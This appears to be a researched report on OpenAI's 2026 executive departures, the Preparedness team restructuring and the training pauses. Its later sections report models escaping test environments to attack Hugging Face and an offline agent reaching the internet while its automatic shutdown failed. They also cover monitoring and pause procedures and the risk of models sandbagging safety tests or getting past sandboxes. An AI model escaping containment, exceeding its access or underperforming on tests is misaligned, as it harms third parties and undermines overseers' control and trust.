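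Rajic treats selling mainly as a science, his former colleagues told Forlini. He uses a system called MEDDPICC, which stands for eight things a salesperson should know about a possible deal. They include who controls the budget, how the customer will decide, what contracts and approvals it needs, and which competitors are bidding. If a salesperson has met an enthusiastic engineer but doesn't know who controls the budget, the deal is less likely to close and should count for less in the forecast. Rajic also tracks how many first meetings and product demonstrations new salespeople arrange. A former colleague said that managers quickly fire those who fall behind.

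This approach should make revenue more predictable, and one of Forlini's sources said predictable revenue was exactly what IPO investors would look for. Rajic's background in security also helps explain why OpenAI chose him. The company wanted to sell businesses more tools for preventing hacks, and it had expanded Daybreak, its main cybersecurity programme, three days before announcing his appointment.

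The method probably changed less than the announcement implied. A former employee told Forlini that Dresser had also pushed for reliable and detailed sales reporting. Her commercial organisation had roughly 1,200 people, and current and former members described its constant changes as exhausting.

Rajic started in the last week of August, so October to December was his first full quarter. Large contracts take time to negotiate, so the autumn plateau in revenue is a poor test of his work. But sources attributed the summer's growth to GPT-5.6 and the plateau partly to GPT-6.2. This suggests that the choice of sales chief has mattered less to OpenAI's revenue than the quality and price of its models.

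### How much of OpenAI Brockman now runs

As other executives left, Brockman took charge of products in the spring and the revenue organisation in July. When Dresser left, he also took over some of the operating duties she had inherited from Lightcap. By late summer he was in charge of ChatGPT, Codex, advertising, core infrastructure, and the health, shopping and personal finance products, according to an interview with the reporter Hayden Field in The Verge's *OpenAI’s executive exodus has one big winner*. Field did not think Brockman had planned this. She said Altman trusted him partly because he had resigned in protest when the board fired Altman in 2023.

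He also began choosing his own managers. Besides hiring Rajic, he promoted Joy Jiao, who had been at OpenAI since 2022, to head of life sciences. The company had broken up OpenAI for Science four months earlier.

By 8 December, Brockman oversaw more than half of the company, according to a Financial Times profile cited in *OpenAI's 'leader in waiting' Greg Brockman on going public* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The profile called him the most plausible successor to Altman, though OpenAI has announced no succession plan. At a Fortune conference that day, an interviewer asked Brockman whether OpenAI might have a new chief executive by the time it listed. He neither confirmed nor denied it, and talked about how often he and Altman speak on the phone.

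The share of OpenAI that reports to Brockman, more than half, is no larger than the two-thirds that had reported to Simo, so the company was already highly centralised before the summer. The main difference is that Brockman controls the computing infrastructure as well as products and sales. Simo ran products and business, while Altman kept control of computing power. When a product team and a sales team both want more chips, Brockman can settle the dispute himself. Field expected this to be one of Brockman's hardest jobs, since research and product teams had long competed for computing power.

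Brockman has described his aim in fairly abstract terms. In July he told reporters, including Axios, that he had spent the previous year on computing power and building models and was now focused on the "compute-powered economy". In December, when asked how to make investors confident, he described OpenAI as a "very simple business" that obtains computing power and resells it "at a positive margin". Lichtenberg notes that he did not address the cash burn. A company can resell computing power at a profit and still lose billions if training new models costs more than that profit.

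His plans for enterprise sales are more concrete. He said in December that OpenAI was "recommitting to" business customers with a larger sales organisation, and he publicly thanked the IT administrators who manage software for their employers. The aim of overtaking Anthropic comes from Axios' anonymous source, not from these remarks. Field reported that OpenAI was also getting advice to distinguish itself from Anthropic before the IPO through consumer products and hardware, so that investors would not see it as a slower copy.

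### A planned clearing, or disorder?

Another source told Axios that people viewed the departures as a "long-overdue clearing of underperforming leadership". Axios attributed them more to strategy than to the usual movement of staff between AI companies. Parekh (2026), in *OpenAI Consolidates under Brockman, pre-IPO*, similarly saw OpenAI changing from a research lab with several prominent executives into an operating company with one person in charge. Brockman told CNBC that the departures were not that unusual and drew attention because OpenAI was always in the spotlight, according to IT之家's *OpenAI总裁布罗克曼回应公司近期高管流失潮* (2026).

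Employees described a much less orderly process to the Financial Times, according to 凤凰网科技. The newspaper counted nearly six reorganisations between January and mid-August. Two people said staff were exhausted and frustrated, and saw a recent share sale as a way out. In that sale, OpenAI bought back nearly $7 billion of shares from employees, some of whom received more than $10 million. Another person described intense internal politics, with executives competing for Altman's attention. Insiders also noticed that several executives moved to new or vaguely defined jobs shortly before they left, as Lightcap and Weil did.

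The newspaper also reported that Simo was still active behind the scenes and spoke to staff almost every day. OpenAI replied that she was carrying out her advisory role as planned. It said of the reorganisations that it was working at an extraordinary pace and was not afraid to change its structure. It later told Forlini that its turnover was similar to that of other fast-growing companies and that it was confident in its remaining leaders.

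The claim about weak leadership doesn't fit all three main exits. Simo left because she was ill. Lightcap said he chose to go, although he had already lost the job of chief operating officer. Dresser's exit fits the claim best if Brockman dismissed her, but it came just after a month of rapid growth. The claim also comes from an anonymous source, and supporters of the new leadership have an obvious reason to describe the old leadership as weak. The frustrated employees were anonymous too, and those hoping to leave may have been unhappier than the rest.

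Both accounts can be partly true, because a chief executive can plan each change and still exhaust the people who work through six of them. Some investors told the Financial Times they were worried about turnover and a lack of strategic focus, while a large shareholder thought tidying up an organisation before a listing was fairly normal. Field's industry sources agreed that changes before an IPO are common, but found it unusual for so many senior executives to leave in such a short time, because it looks bad to investors.

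Field also suggested that leaving posts unfilled would cut costs before the IPO, but even a saving of $100 million a year in executive pay would be only about 0.2% of the cash shortfall OpenAI expected in 2026.

### The people hired to raise revenue

OpenAI lost much of its commercial leadership, as well as several executives who left safety and ethics posts that summer. The table covers April to August and includes Kaylin Voss, whose resignation The Information reported in *Key OpenAI Sales Executive Kaylin Voss Resigns*.

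| Executive | Commercial role | Exit in 2026 | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kate Rouch | Chief marketing officer | April | Stepped down to recover from cancer |
| Srinivas Narayanan | Technology chief for business applications | April | Announced in the same month as Peebles's and Weil's exits |
| Barret Zoph | Head of enterprise sales | June | Left five months after rejoining OpenAI |
| Fidji Simo | CEO of Applications | 9 July | Became a part-time adviser because of illness |
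| Brad Lightcap | Former chief operating officer | 11 August | Left to start something new |
| Denise Dresser | Chief revenue officer | 13 August | Replaced by Rajic after eight months |
| Kaylin Voss | Head of sales for the Americas | About 20 August | Resigned after five months to return to Salesforce |

Having jobs close to revenue did not protect Zoph, Dresser or Voss. OpenAI had hired or rehired all three within the previous nine months to sell to businesses, the market in which it most wanted to beat Anthropic.

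The commercial work was safer, because OpenAI named Dresser's successor in the same notice that announced her exit. It also said it had hired a recruiting firm, RPT Partners, to help build a larger sales organisation.

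## The Preparedness team and the other safety groups

OpenAI replaced Dresser immediately but did not name a successor to Dylan Scandinaro, the head of the Preparedness team, when he moved to other work that summer. The Financial Times reported in mid-August that OpenAI had disbanded his team at the end of July and given its work to senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI denies disbanding it. How much the change matters depends on what the team did and how much power it had.

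### What the team did

OpenAI announced the Preparedness team in 2023. In a statement for that year's AI Safety Summit in Britain, the company wrote that it was "standing up a dedicated team (Preparedness)" to do the research and monitoring behind a new policy on catastrophic risks. OpenAI (2023) published the first version of that policy, the Preparedness Framework, in December. In it, the company also created a Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different departments.

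The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), covers only "severe harm", which means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability that could lead to such harm and has set two thresholds for each, which the table gives in simplified form.

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
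| Biological and chemical | Helps someone with basic technical training create a known threat | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological one without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on fairly well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help |
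| AI self-improvement | Is worth as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research |

OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before it releases a model at the High level. A model at the Critical level needs them during development, which OpenAI has to halt until it has worked out what those safeguards should be.

The process starts with automated tests. For biological weapons, these cover every stage from the first idea to the release of the agent, including laboratory troubleshooting. Testers give the model the best tools available and use a version that rarely refuses, because a determined attacker would try to get round refusals. If the results are unclear, specialists can run slower studies, such as laboratory trials.

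The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, which judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. If it has, the group reviews a second report on the planned safeguards and recommends whether to go ahead. OpenAI's chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision.

The Preparedness team worked mostly at the start of this process. It assessed whether models posed severe or catastrophic risks and looked for ways to reduce them, according to 凤凰网科技's account of a Financial Times report. It had no formal vote on releases. The 2025 Framework doesn't name the team and refers only to "our team" where it explains who develops the tests.

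Scandinaro took over in February 2026, when OpenAI hired him from Anthropic. He held the post for about five months, by the count in The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), which cites The Verge for the hire.

### Departures and mergers, February to August

OpenAI had dissolved two other safety groups in 2024, the Superalignment team and the AGI Readiness team. According to Obsolete, the Superalignment team worked on how to build smarter-than-human AI safely. The AGI Readiness team advised on how prepared the company and the world were for such systems.

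Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had also broken up Mission Alignment in recent weeks and moved its seven employees to other teams. OpenAI confirmed the reassignments to TechCrunch, according to Ropek (2026) in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*.

Accounts differ on what Mission Alignment was for. Platformer describes a team created in September 2024 to promote OpenAI's stated mission, that artificial general intelligence should benefit all of humanity. Ropek quotes a company description of work to keep AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values", which sounds more like technical research. Either way, OpenAI also hired Scandinaro to run Preparedness in February, so that month was not simply a retreat from safety work.

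Joshua Achiam, who had led Mission Alignment, became OpenAI's "chief futurist". He had left by mid-August, which fit a pattern insiders had noticed with Lightcap and Weil.

The larger change came in July. On Friday the 10th, the day after Simo gave up her full-time role, WIRED reported that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice-president of research and safety (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems while OpenAI looked for a permanent one.

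Heidecke had joined in 2021 and run safety systems since 2024. His responsibilities included the dangerous-capability evaluations that the Preparedness Framework depends on, so the merger affected Preparedness three weeks before the reported split.

Sandhini Agarwal, who had previously led AI safety teams at OpenAI, also left in July, Axios reports. In the week of 10 August, the Financial Times reported that Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, had left after less than a year in the job. Axios also cites a WIRED report that the teams responsible for aligning OpenAI's most powerful models were going through a messy reorganisation.

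By mid-August, the people who had run safety systems, ethics and Mission Alignment at the start of the year had all left the company. Scandinaro was still there, but in a different job.

### The Financial Times report and OpenAI's denial

Several people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July and then made senior staff within existing teams responsible for separate areas, such as biological and cyber risks. Two people said that Scandinaro had moved to a new job studying the safety implications of recursively self-improving AI, systems that can increase their own abilities and train other models.

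OpenAI disputed this on 18 August, after other outlets had repeated it. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told The Next Web. The company said its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. The Next Web added the statement to the top of its article and admitted it should have asked for comment before publishing. It noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

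Both sides say that different senior people are responsible for different kinds of risk. OpenAI's three areas are the same three as in the Framework, so the company seems to have divided the work using categories it already had. Scandinaro's new subject is close to the third area, and he may be its research leader, although OpenAI has not said so. If he is, he has gone from heading the whole team to running one part of its former work.

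The Financial Times and OpenAI disagree about whether these people still form a team. OpenAI could have supported its denial by naming a current head of Preparedness or saying how many people work there, but it did neither. The three leaders all report to Jain, but she also runs OpenAI's other safety work. The Financial Times is therefore probably right that Preparedness no longer exists as a separate unit with its own head, though OpenAI can fairly say that people still do the work under a single executive.

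The Next Web went further than either the Financial Times or OpenAI in its account of the split, writing critically that decisions about critical risks now rest with senior people "inside the teams shipping the product". The Financial Times, according to secondhand reports, mentioned only existing teams. According to OpenAI's statement, the research leaders report to the head of safety, which suggests that they work in the safety organisation and not under Sottiaux or another product manager.

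### What OpenAI called "streamlining"

Many readers learned of the split from a headline that seemed to include OpenAI's own explanation. *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026), an Engadget article of 17 August, connected the word "streamlining" directly to the team. The Next Web repeated the connection and credited Engadget.

凤凰网科技 gives a different account of the same Financial Times article, reporting that OpenAI explained the recent executive departures as part of streamlining the organisation before its IPO. That sentence directly follows the paragraph about the Preparedness team, so someone reading quickly could easily think "streamlining" refers to the team.

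The Chinese version is more likely to be right. It relays the report much more fully and says explicitly that the explanation was about executives. Other summaries don't attribute the word to OpenAI as a reason for the split. CTech gives Brockman's reason instead. The Verge, in *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team*, calls the split the latest shake-up of OpenAI's safety teams on the way to an IPO, but that is the reporter's description, not the company's. It would also have been odd for OpenAI to tell one newspaper that it had disbanded the team to streamline the company, and then deny a few days later that it had disbanded it.

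If this reading is correct, OpenAI has not publicly given the IPO as a reason for splitting the Preparedness team. It did give the IPO as a reason for losing executives. That may explain why Heidecke, Achiam and Bakalar, who were among the recent departures in the article, left, but it doesn't apply to Scandinaro, who stayed.

### Who can stop a release?

The table compares the arrangements before and after the summer.

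| | First half of 2026 | From August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Leads the risk assessments | Scandinaro, for all areas | Separate leaders for cyber, biological and chemical, and self-improvement risks |
| Runs the safety organisation | Heidecke | Jain, under Glaese |
| Recommends safeguards | Safety Advisory Group | Safety Advisory Group |
| Makes the final decision | Altman or someone he designates | The same, under the published Framework |
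| Can reverse that decision | The board, whose Safety and Security Committee can review decisions | The same, under the published Framework |
| Number of staff on the work | Not public | Not public |

The Preparedness team never had the formal right to approve or stop a release, so the restructuring did not move that right. The Next Web wrote that under the old structure "a named team owned that call", but this contradicts the Framework, under which even the Safety Advisory Group can only make recommendations. OpenAI's leaders appoint the group's members and chair and can make decisions without it. The Framework also says that the group has no ability to "filibuster".

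The team's influence was informal, which made it easier to lose without anyone noticing. Suppose the tests for biological risk give a borderline result a week before a launch. The head of a separate team can ask colleagues in the other areas to help repeat the tests, and can tell the Safety Advisory Group that the whole team wants more time. A research leader for biology can ask for the same thing, but has to go through Jain, whose manager is also responsible for research. A Prism engineer has the same problem under Sottiaux.

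The reporting line may have changed less than the new titles suggest. Stan notes that July's merger was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader; safety staff may therefore have been used to the arrangement. Jain's position is unclear. She was interim head in July, while the August statement called her "our head of safety" without announcing a permanent appointment.

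The Next Web wrote that nobody appeared to have lost a job in the split. But it did not say how many people the team had before, so readers cannot tell whether the three areas together had more people or fewer.

Staff gained more authority that summer to stop experiments themselves, though they still have to wait for Altman's decision on releases. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on the same day as the denial, describes a new system for monitoring models in training and testing. If the system detects a likely violation of an important security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. They have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

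### Did the Framework change?

The published Preparedness Framework stayed the same through the split. On 1 September, a month after the split reportedly happened, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated an upcoming model Critical for cybersecurity "under our Preparedness Framework" and linked to the announcement of the April 2025 version. The Safety Advisory Group also remained in place. In October, three dismissed researchers addressed an open letter to it, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026).

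Several outlets reported in August that OpenAI would rewrite the Framework. eWeek (2026) wrote in *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* that OpenAI was "rewriting the whole thing", and Constantin (2026) used similar language in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI itself wrote, more mildly, that it "will evolve" the Framework and that it needed a broader approach that would build on the current version and extend beyond it. The 2025 text had already said that OpenAI expected to update the Framework before any model reached the Critical level.

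The tracking service ConductAtlas (2026) found that by 19 August OpenAI had replaced the April 2025 announcement featured on its main safety page with the new post on pacing. This did not change the policy.

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it meets new legal requirements in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026). The company said the Preparedness Framework was still "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. According to the new document, the two overlap, but the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently and applies in some situations that the law doesn't cover.

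The head of safety systems, the chief information security officer and the general counsel are among those who can propose changes to the newer document, the Frontier Governance Framework, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. Heidecke, who was head of safety systems, left about six weeks after OpenAI published the framework. ConductAtlas compared the web page about the framework on 21 July, before the split, and 11 August, after it, and found that only a link to another article had changed.

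Changes in who applies the Framework are harder to track than changes to its text. Members of the Safety Advisory Group serve one-year terms, and OpenAI expects the chair to rotate, so the leadership could replace the whole group without changing the Framework. The Next Web noted that OpenAI had not said who made the August decision to slow work on its next model.

The later posts give some idea of where the policy is heading. The 2025 Framework sorts risks mainly by subject. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on 18 November, instead arranges the company's safeguards by the stage of a model's life, with containment during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse after release. If a revised Framework follows the same plan, the division of staff by subject may be temporary.

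### Integrated or separate?

Brockman defended the change in general terms. According to CTech, he said that OpenAI's technical progress required "more robust" safeguards and that the company had reorganised for "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development".

A reasonable argument for this is that a central team can become a place where warnings "go to be filed rather than acted on", as The Next Web put it, because its members assess models that other people build. Many security departments have moved specialists into engineering teams for this reason, according to the same article. OpenAI's Framework strengthens the argument because a Critical model needs safeguards during development, so an assessment just before release comes too late. A cyber specialist who works beside the people training a model may hear within days of a sudden jump in its abilities.

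Critics' first worry is that nobody now sees the whole risk, which is a serious objection because the three areas are not independent. The Framework warns that a model with strong hacking skills and the ability to act alone for long periods could get past the sandboxes and monitors that OpenAI uses to track every other risk. It also lists abilities that belong to no single area, such as deliberately doing badly on safety tests. If a model can do this, a low score for biology may be worthless, and the person who discovers the deception may be working on a different area.

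The claim that no single group has an overview is too strong, because all three research leaders report to Jain and the Safety Advisory Group exists to consider the areas together. OpenAI seems to have lost an overview among the people who run the tests every day. An executive or a committee depends on reports, and a report on one area may leave out a detail that matters to another.

The second worry is about independence, because three specialists in three places may each accept a risk that they would have challenged together. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, wrote at the time that technology companies can weaken their critics by trying to "sow division among those raising concerns or challenging their power" (quoted in Fortune, 2024). Krueger was writing about earlier events, though, and there is no public evidence that OpenAI divided the team for this purpose.

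Jan Leike's remark that safety at OpenAI had taken a back seat to "shiny products" is also from 2024, when he resigned as co-leader of Superalignment. Fortune quoted it in May 2024, but The Next Web presents it as something he told the Financial Times in connection with the 2026 split. The remark is evidence that insiders have had this complaint since at least 2024, but it does not concern Preparedness specifically.

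A safety specialist can work beside model developers every day and stay independent by reporting to someone who gains nothing from a launch. Many banks do this with staff who check traders' risks. OpenAI brought its specialists closer to model development, but it also put the head of safety under an executive who runs research. Brockman's argument supports the first change much more than the second.

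On 7 August, about a week after the reported split, OpenAI determined that its unreleased Astra model might have reached the Critical level. It slowed development, which according to Fortune (2026) included its first pause for safety reasons. The process could evidently still lead to an unwelcome finding, but this one came so soon after the split that the old team may have designed the tests and done much of the work before it was divided.

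### Does commercial pressure explain the split?

OpenAI had little money to save by dividing the team. If nobody lost a job, the split cut no salaries, and even a large safety team would cost very little compared with a $45 billion cash shortfall. The team also didn't run a consumer app like Sora, which used chips every time someone opened it.

The IPO is a possible motive, but there is little evidence for it if "streamlining" refers to the executives. Investors may like a simpler organisation, but they are also likely to ask about safety. OpenAI had just disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Splitting the catastrophic-risk team within weeks of that disclosure gave investors another reason to worry, which makes the IPO a less likely motive.

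Competition with Anthropic is harder to dismiss as a motive, because a company that wants to release models faster has a reason to weaken people who ask for delays. The Next Web asks whether OpenAI had come to regard safety as a side quest, and one person close to the company described to the Financial Times "a bubbling sense of anxiety that they're not focused enough on the ball". But none of the instructions to staff quoted from December or March list safety among the distractions. The best evidence for this motive would be a launch that the Preparedness team held up, and nobody has publicly identified one.

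The simplest explanation is that OpenAI was completing the reorganisation it had started on 10 July. Chen had put research and safety under one executive, Heidecke had gone, and a separate Preparedness team no longer fitted the new structure very well. Brockman's talk of deeper integration fits both that merger and the split. Commercial pressure may have contributed to the merger, but the public evidence doesn't establish that it did.

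### The researchers dismissed in the autumn

On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers over claims that they had shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. The researchers were Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) links them to the investigation into the Hugging Face incident.

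A week later the three published a letter to the Safety Advisory Group, the board's Safety and Security Committee and the Mission Advisory Council. They denied mishandling sensitive information and wrote that OpenAI's statements about the dismissals had made former colleagues "afraid to speak and operate" in ways that had been normal at the company.

*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), an Associated Press report, gives some details from Korbak and Balesni. Korbak said OpenAI told him it had fired him over how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and that OpenAI itself had brought in to investigate the incident. "Talking to METR" was his job, he said, and the company gave him no further explanation. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep advanced AI possible to monitor, and according to the letter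 he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes that OpenAI fired them "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation".

OpenAI answered on 9 October with an internal memo and a public post. It accused the three of a "significant breach of trust" and said a thorough investigation had found that "they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Chan notes that the company gave no further specifics.

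The two accounts may be less contradictory than they sound, because an employee can have permission to talk to METR and still tell it something that company policy forbids. Deciding between them would require seeing the policy, the messages and the terms of METR's work, none of which OpenAI included in its public statement. Balesni's claim about motive is his own inference. Chan describes the dismissals as one of the signs of turmoil over safety at several AI companies, but doesn't connect them with the summer's reorganisation or the IPO.

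The fear the researchers describe does not depend on who is right. OpenAI's Framework provides for outside evaluators to test its models and invites any employee to report a possible violation. Staff who can't tell what their colleagues did wrong may decide it is safest to tell an evaluator as little as possible. The three asked OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors work inside the company.

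## The pause in frontier training in August 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI responded by stopping some of the training its next products depended on, even though Anthropic already had more revenue. Of the company's decisions that year, this is the hardest to explain as a way of making money.

Many readers learned of the pause on 18 August from TIME, which had interviewed Altman. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that OpenAI had paused frontier training and shifted resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped. This is broadly right, but it merges several pauses with different dates and mentions only one of the two models involved. The other, according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026), was GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers were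 already using.

### What OpenAI paused, and for how long

Much of the paused work was reinforcement learning (RL), a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the results, and the model learns to repeat what scored well. A model learning to program or do office work needs to run code and use tools during this stage, which gives it more chances to reach systems it should not.

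The table combines three OpenAI posts with two news reports, Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026) and BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

| What OpenAI paused | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access | Immediately after the July incident | Resumed one by one under new controls |
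| RL training of the latest models meant for release | Late July | Two weeks later |
| The largest planned RL run | Before 18 August | 28 August |
| Work on the Astra model that fell below a new security standard | 7 August | Resumed gradually; much of it still paused on 18 August |
| Training, testing and tool use of the most capable models | Announced 25 September | Resumption announced 23 October |

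The two-week pause was over before OpenAI announced it, although ABC News wrote that the company "would pause" training. On 18 August, only the largest run and some of the Astra work were still on hold. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that smaller training runs and work on customer products continued. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* also stresses that the pause was not a freeze, and calls OpenAI's term for it, "pacing", deliberately fuzzy.

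OpenAI has not named the person who ordered the pause. Its posts use "we", and Altman and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, defended the decision in public. Altman must at least have accepted it.

The dates suggest that the Hugging Face incident prompted the first pause, and OpenAI wrote on 1 September that it had paused training after the incident to harden its systems. In August, however, it told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". The Preparedness Framework probably did not force the first pause, because its rule on halting development applies only to models at the Critical level, and in late July nobody at the company had found that a model had reached that level.

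### Did work on Astra stop on 7 August?

On 7 August, OpenAI paused the Astra activities that did not yet meet its stricter security requirements. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company "cannot rule out" that the model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, a conclusion it had come to the night before the pause, after a few days of tests. Reports that OpenAI stopped all work on Astra because the model had reached that level are therefore wrong about both the extent of the pause and the reason for it. Three days after the pause, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI still intended to release the model.

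On 1 September, OpenAI made a firm finding that Astra's cyber risk was Critical, after experts had watched the model discover unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turn them into working attacks. OpenAI had rated every earlier model High or lower, according to *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026). Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face incident, so the incident and Astra's cyber risk were separate reasons for OpenAI to slow down that summer.

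In the same post that rated Astra Critical, OpenAI said its safeguards were good enough for release. It reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test of attempts to get forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also built a test modelled on the July incident, with tempting targets placed outside the assigned task. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went after those targets in 56% of tests and Astra in none. This is a large improvement on a known problem, but a test built around one incident is weaker evidence about kinds of escape that OpenAI had not yet seen.

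OpenAI also said it would at first give only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced hacking features, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The company warned that the safeguards might interrupt other customers' legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security.

### The staff and computing power that moved to safety

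Altman told TIME that the slowdown had shifted a significant amount of computing power and many researchers to alignment research and monitoring, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI slows the frontier to regain control*. Alignment research aims to make models behave as their developers intend. The newsletter reports no figures from him, and OpenAI doesn't say in its posts how many people moved or for how long.

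OpenAI estimated on 18 August that its expanded monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it monitored. If a group of agents under test needs 1,000 chips, monitoring them takes roughly another 200. The estimate covers only the monitored activity, so it does not mean that OpenAI moved a fifth of its chips to safety, and the percentage varied widely from task to task. But the company was short of chips, and the monitoring would continue to use them after the pause.

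Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was also increasing the computing power it devoted to understanding how its models reason, but gives no amount. Counts of staff and chips before and after the shift toward safety research would show whether it was large and whether it lasted beyond the autumn.

### A second escape and a longer pause

The August measures failed within five weeks. On 20 September an OpenAI agent that was supposed to be offline reached the internet and sent questions to a public chatbot. The company disclosed this on 25 September and paused again. "All inference for our most capable models remains stopped," wrote Micah Carroll, OpenAI's "RSI Preparedness Lead". RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, so the title suggests that Carroll rather than Scandinaro now led that part of the divided Preparedness work.

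The new monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). But the automatic shutdown failed, and the agent ran for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand, although the August rules allowed only 30 minutes.

This second pause lasted about four weeks, twice as long as the first, and covered more work. OpenAI abandoned the training run of the model involved and planned to start a new one. When it resumed frontier training in October, it barred the models from the internet.

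### Altman's calls to slow down

Altman had said on a podcast on 28 July that OpenAI might need to pace its development, according to the news site Forkast. On 18 August he wrote on X that the whole field would have to agree on safety standards but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime".

Altman was more cautious with his staff. At a companywide meeting in the week of 7 September, he said that OpenAI could slow its development, possibly together with several other labs, though some might refuse. Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Tells OpenAI Staff Company May Slow Cutting-Edge AI Development* (2026) relays this account from Bloomberg. OpenAI had also asked members of Congress whether competition law would allow rivals to slow down together. An agreement among competitors to delay products can look like a cartel. Later that month Altman backed a call by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's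 chief executive, to slow development, which TechSpot says helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit.

Pachocki went further than Altman. He argued that labs may need to slow down as AI does more of their research and monitoring becomes less reliable, according to Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits on AI Research*. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, pointed out that over the same weekend OpenAI published an account of how it was using AI to speed up its own research. The argument and the account are compatible if OpenAI wanted all labs to slow down but did not want to do so alone for long. In October, OpenAI listed "pacing the frontier" as a joint task for labs and governments in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, and promised concrete proposals soon.

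Meanwhile, OpenAI released Astra. The research group Epoch AI had scored GPT-6 Astra by 11 November and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by 17 November. A week later, Axios's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) reported that many staff at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases, but did not promise to hold back any model.

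### A safety decision, or protection for the business?

OpenAI had good business reasons to pause. It had submitted its draft S-1 only six weeks before it discovered the attack, and it was asking companies to let its agents work unsupervised on their computers. Another break-in could have frightened customers and investors. The July incident also led to a Senate investigation. The Deep View praised the slowdown but added that it was good PR.

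Political pressure was growing too. TechSpot reports that the August announcement came just over a week after Senator Bernie Sanders threatened action against companies that did not slow down. Rep. Ted Lieu's office also publicised a proposed AI Kill Switch Act. Sanders's threat may have affected when OpenAI announced the slowdown, but it can't have caused the two-week pause, which had already started.

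The Astra decision is harder to explain as damage control. Nobody outside OpenAI knew how the model had done in its tests, and the company published its doubts within a day. It also voluntarily told the White House that it planned to delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI could not count on its main rival to wait, because in February Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had also paused some training by early September. This reduced OpenAI's competitive disadvantage, but OpenAI had acted first.

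A warning about Astra's hacking ability also works as advertising, because companies that want to find their own weak points may pay for a model that can break into well-protected systems. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features* that OpenAI sees defensive cybersecurity sales as critical revenue and a main priority for Rajic. The company gave up some of those sales at first by restricting access, but the publicity may have helped it win others later.

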